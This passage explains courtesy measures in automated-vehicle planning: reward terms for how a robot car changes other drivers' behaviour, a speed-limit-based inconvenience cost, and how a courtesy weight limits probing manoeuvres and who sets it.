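The first distribution describes what the other driver would do if the robot weren't there, and the second what they would do given the robot's plan. The reward is 1 if the two are identical. Suppose a driver has a 90 percent chance of keeping their speed and a 10 percent chance of braking without the robot, but a merge would change these to 20 and 80 percent. The reward for merging is then about 0.32. To calculate it, the robot needs a model of how people drive when it isn't there, as well as a model of how they react to it.

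This measure penalises helpful changes as well as harmful ones. If the robot slows early for an obstacle that the driver behind hasn't noticed, making that driver slow down too, the robot loses reward even though it may have prevented a crash. The first definition handles this case better, as long as the driver's cost function includes the danger.

*Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses a simpler measure for a driver following another car. It adds up the squared difference between the driver's speed and the speed limit, on the assumption that people would drive at the limit if nothing were in their way. This is easy to calculate, but wrong for anyone who prefers to drive more slowly. If the limit is 25 metres per second and a driver is happy at 22, the measure adds 9 to the robot's penalty at every time step, even though the driver isn't inconvenienced.

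A courtesy cost can discourage probing without ruling it out. In the earlier merging example, a nudge was worth 2 to the robot when it was evenly unsure about the driver, and half of all nudges made the driver brake. If the inconvenience of braking is 1, a nudge causes an average inconvenience of 0.5, so the robot will still nudge unless the courtesy weight is above 4. The calculation also depends on the robot's estimate of that inconvenience. A driver with a sleeping child in the back, or a lorry close behind, may mind braking far more than the average driver in the training data.

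The designer still has to choose how much weight the robot gives to courtesy. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* suggests learning the weight from human drivers, which would make robots about as considerate as the drivers recorded, or setting it higher, particularly for cars without passengers. The other driver has no say in either method, but bears the inconvenience whatever weight the designer chooses.
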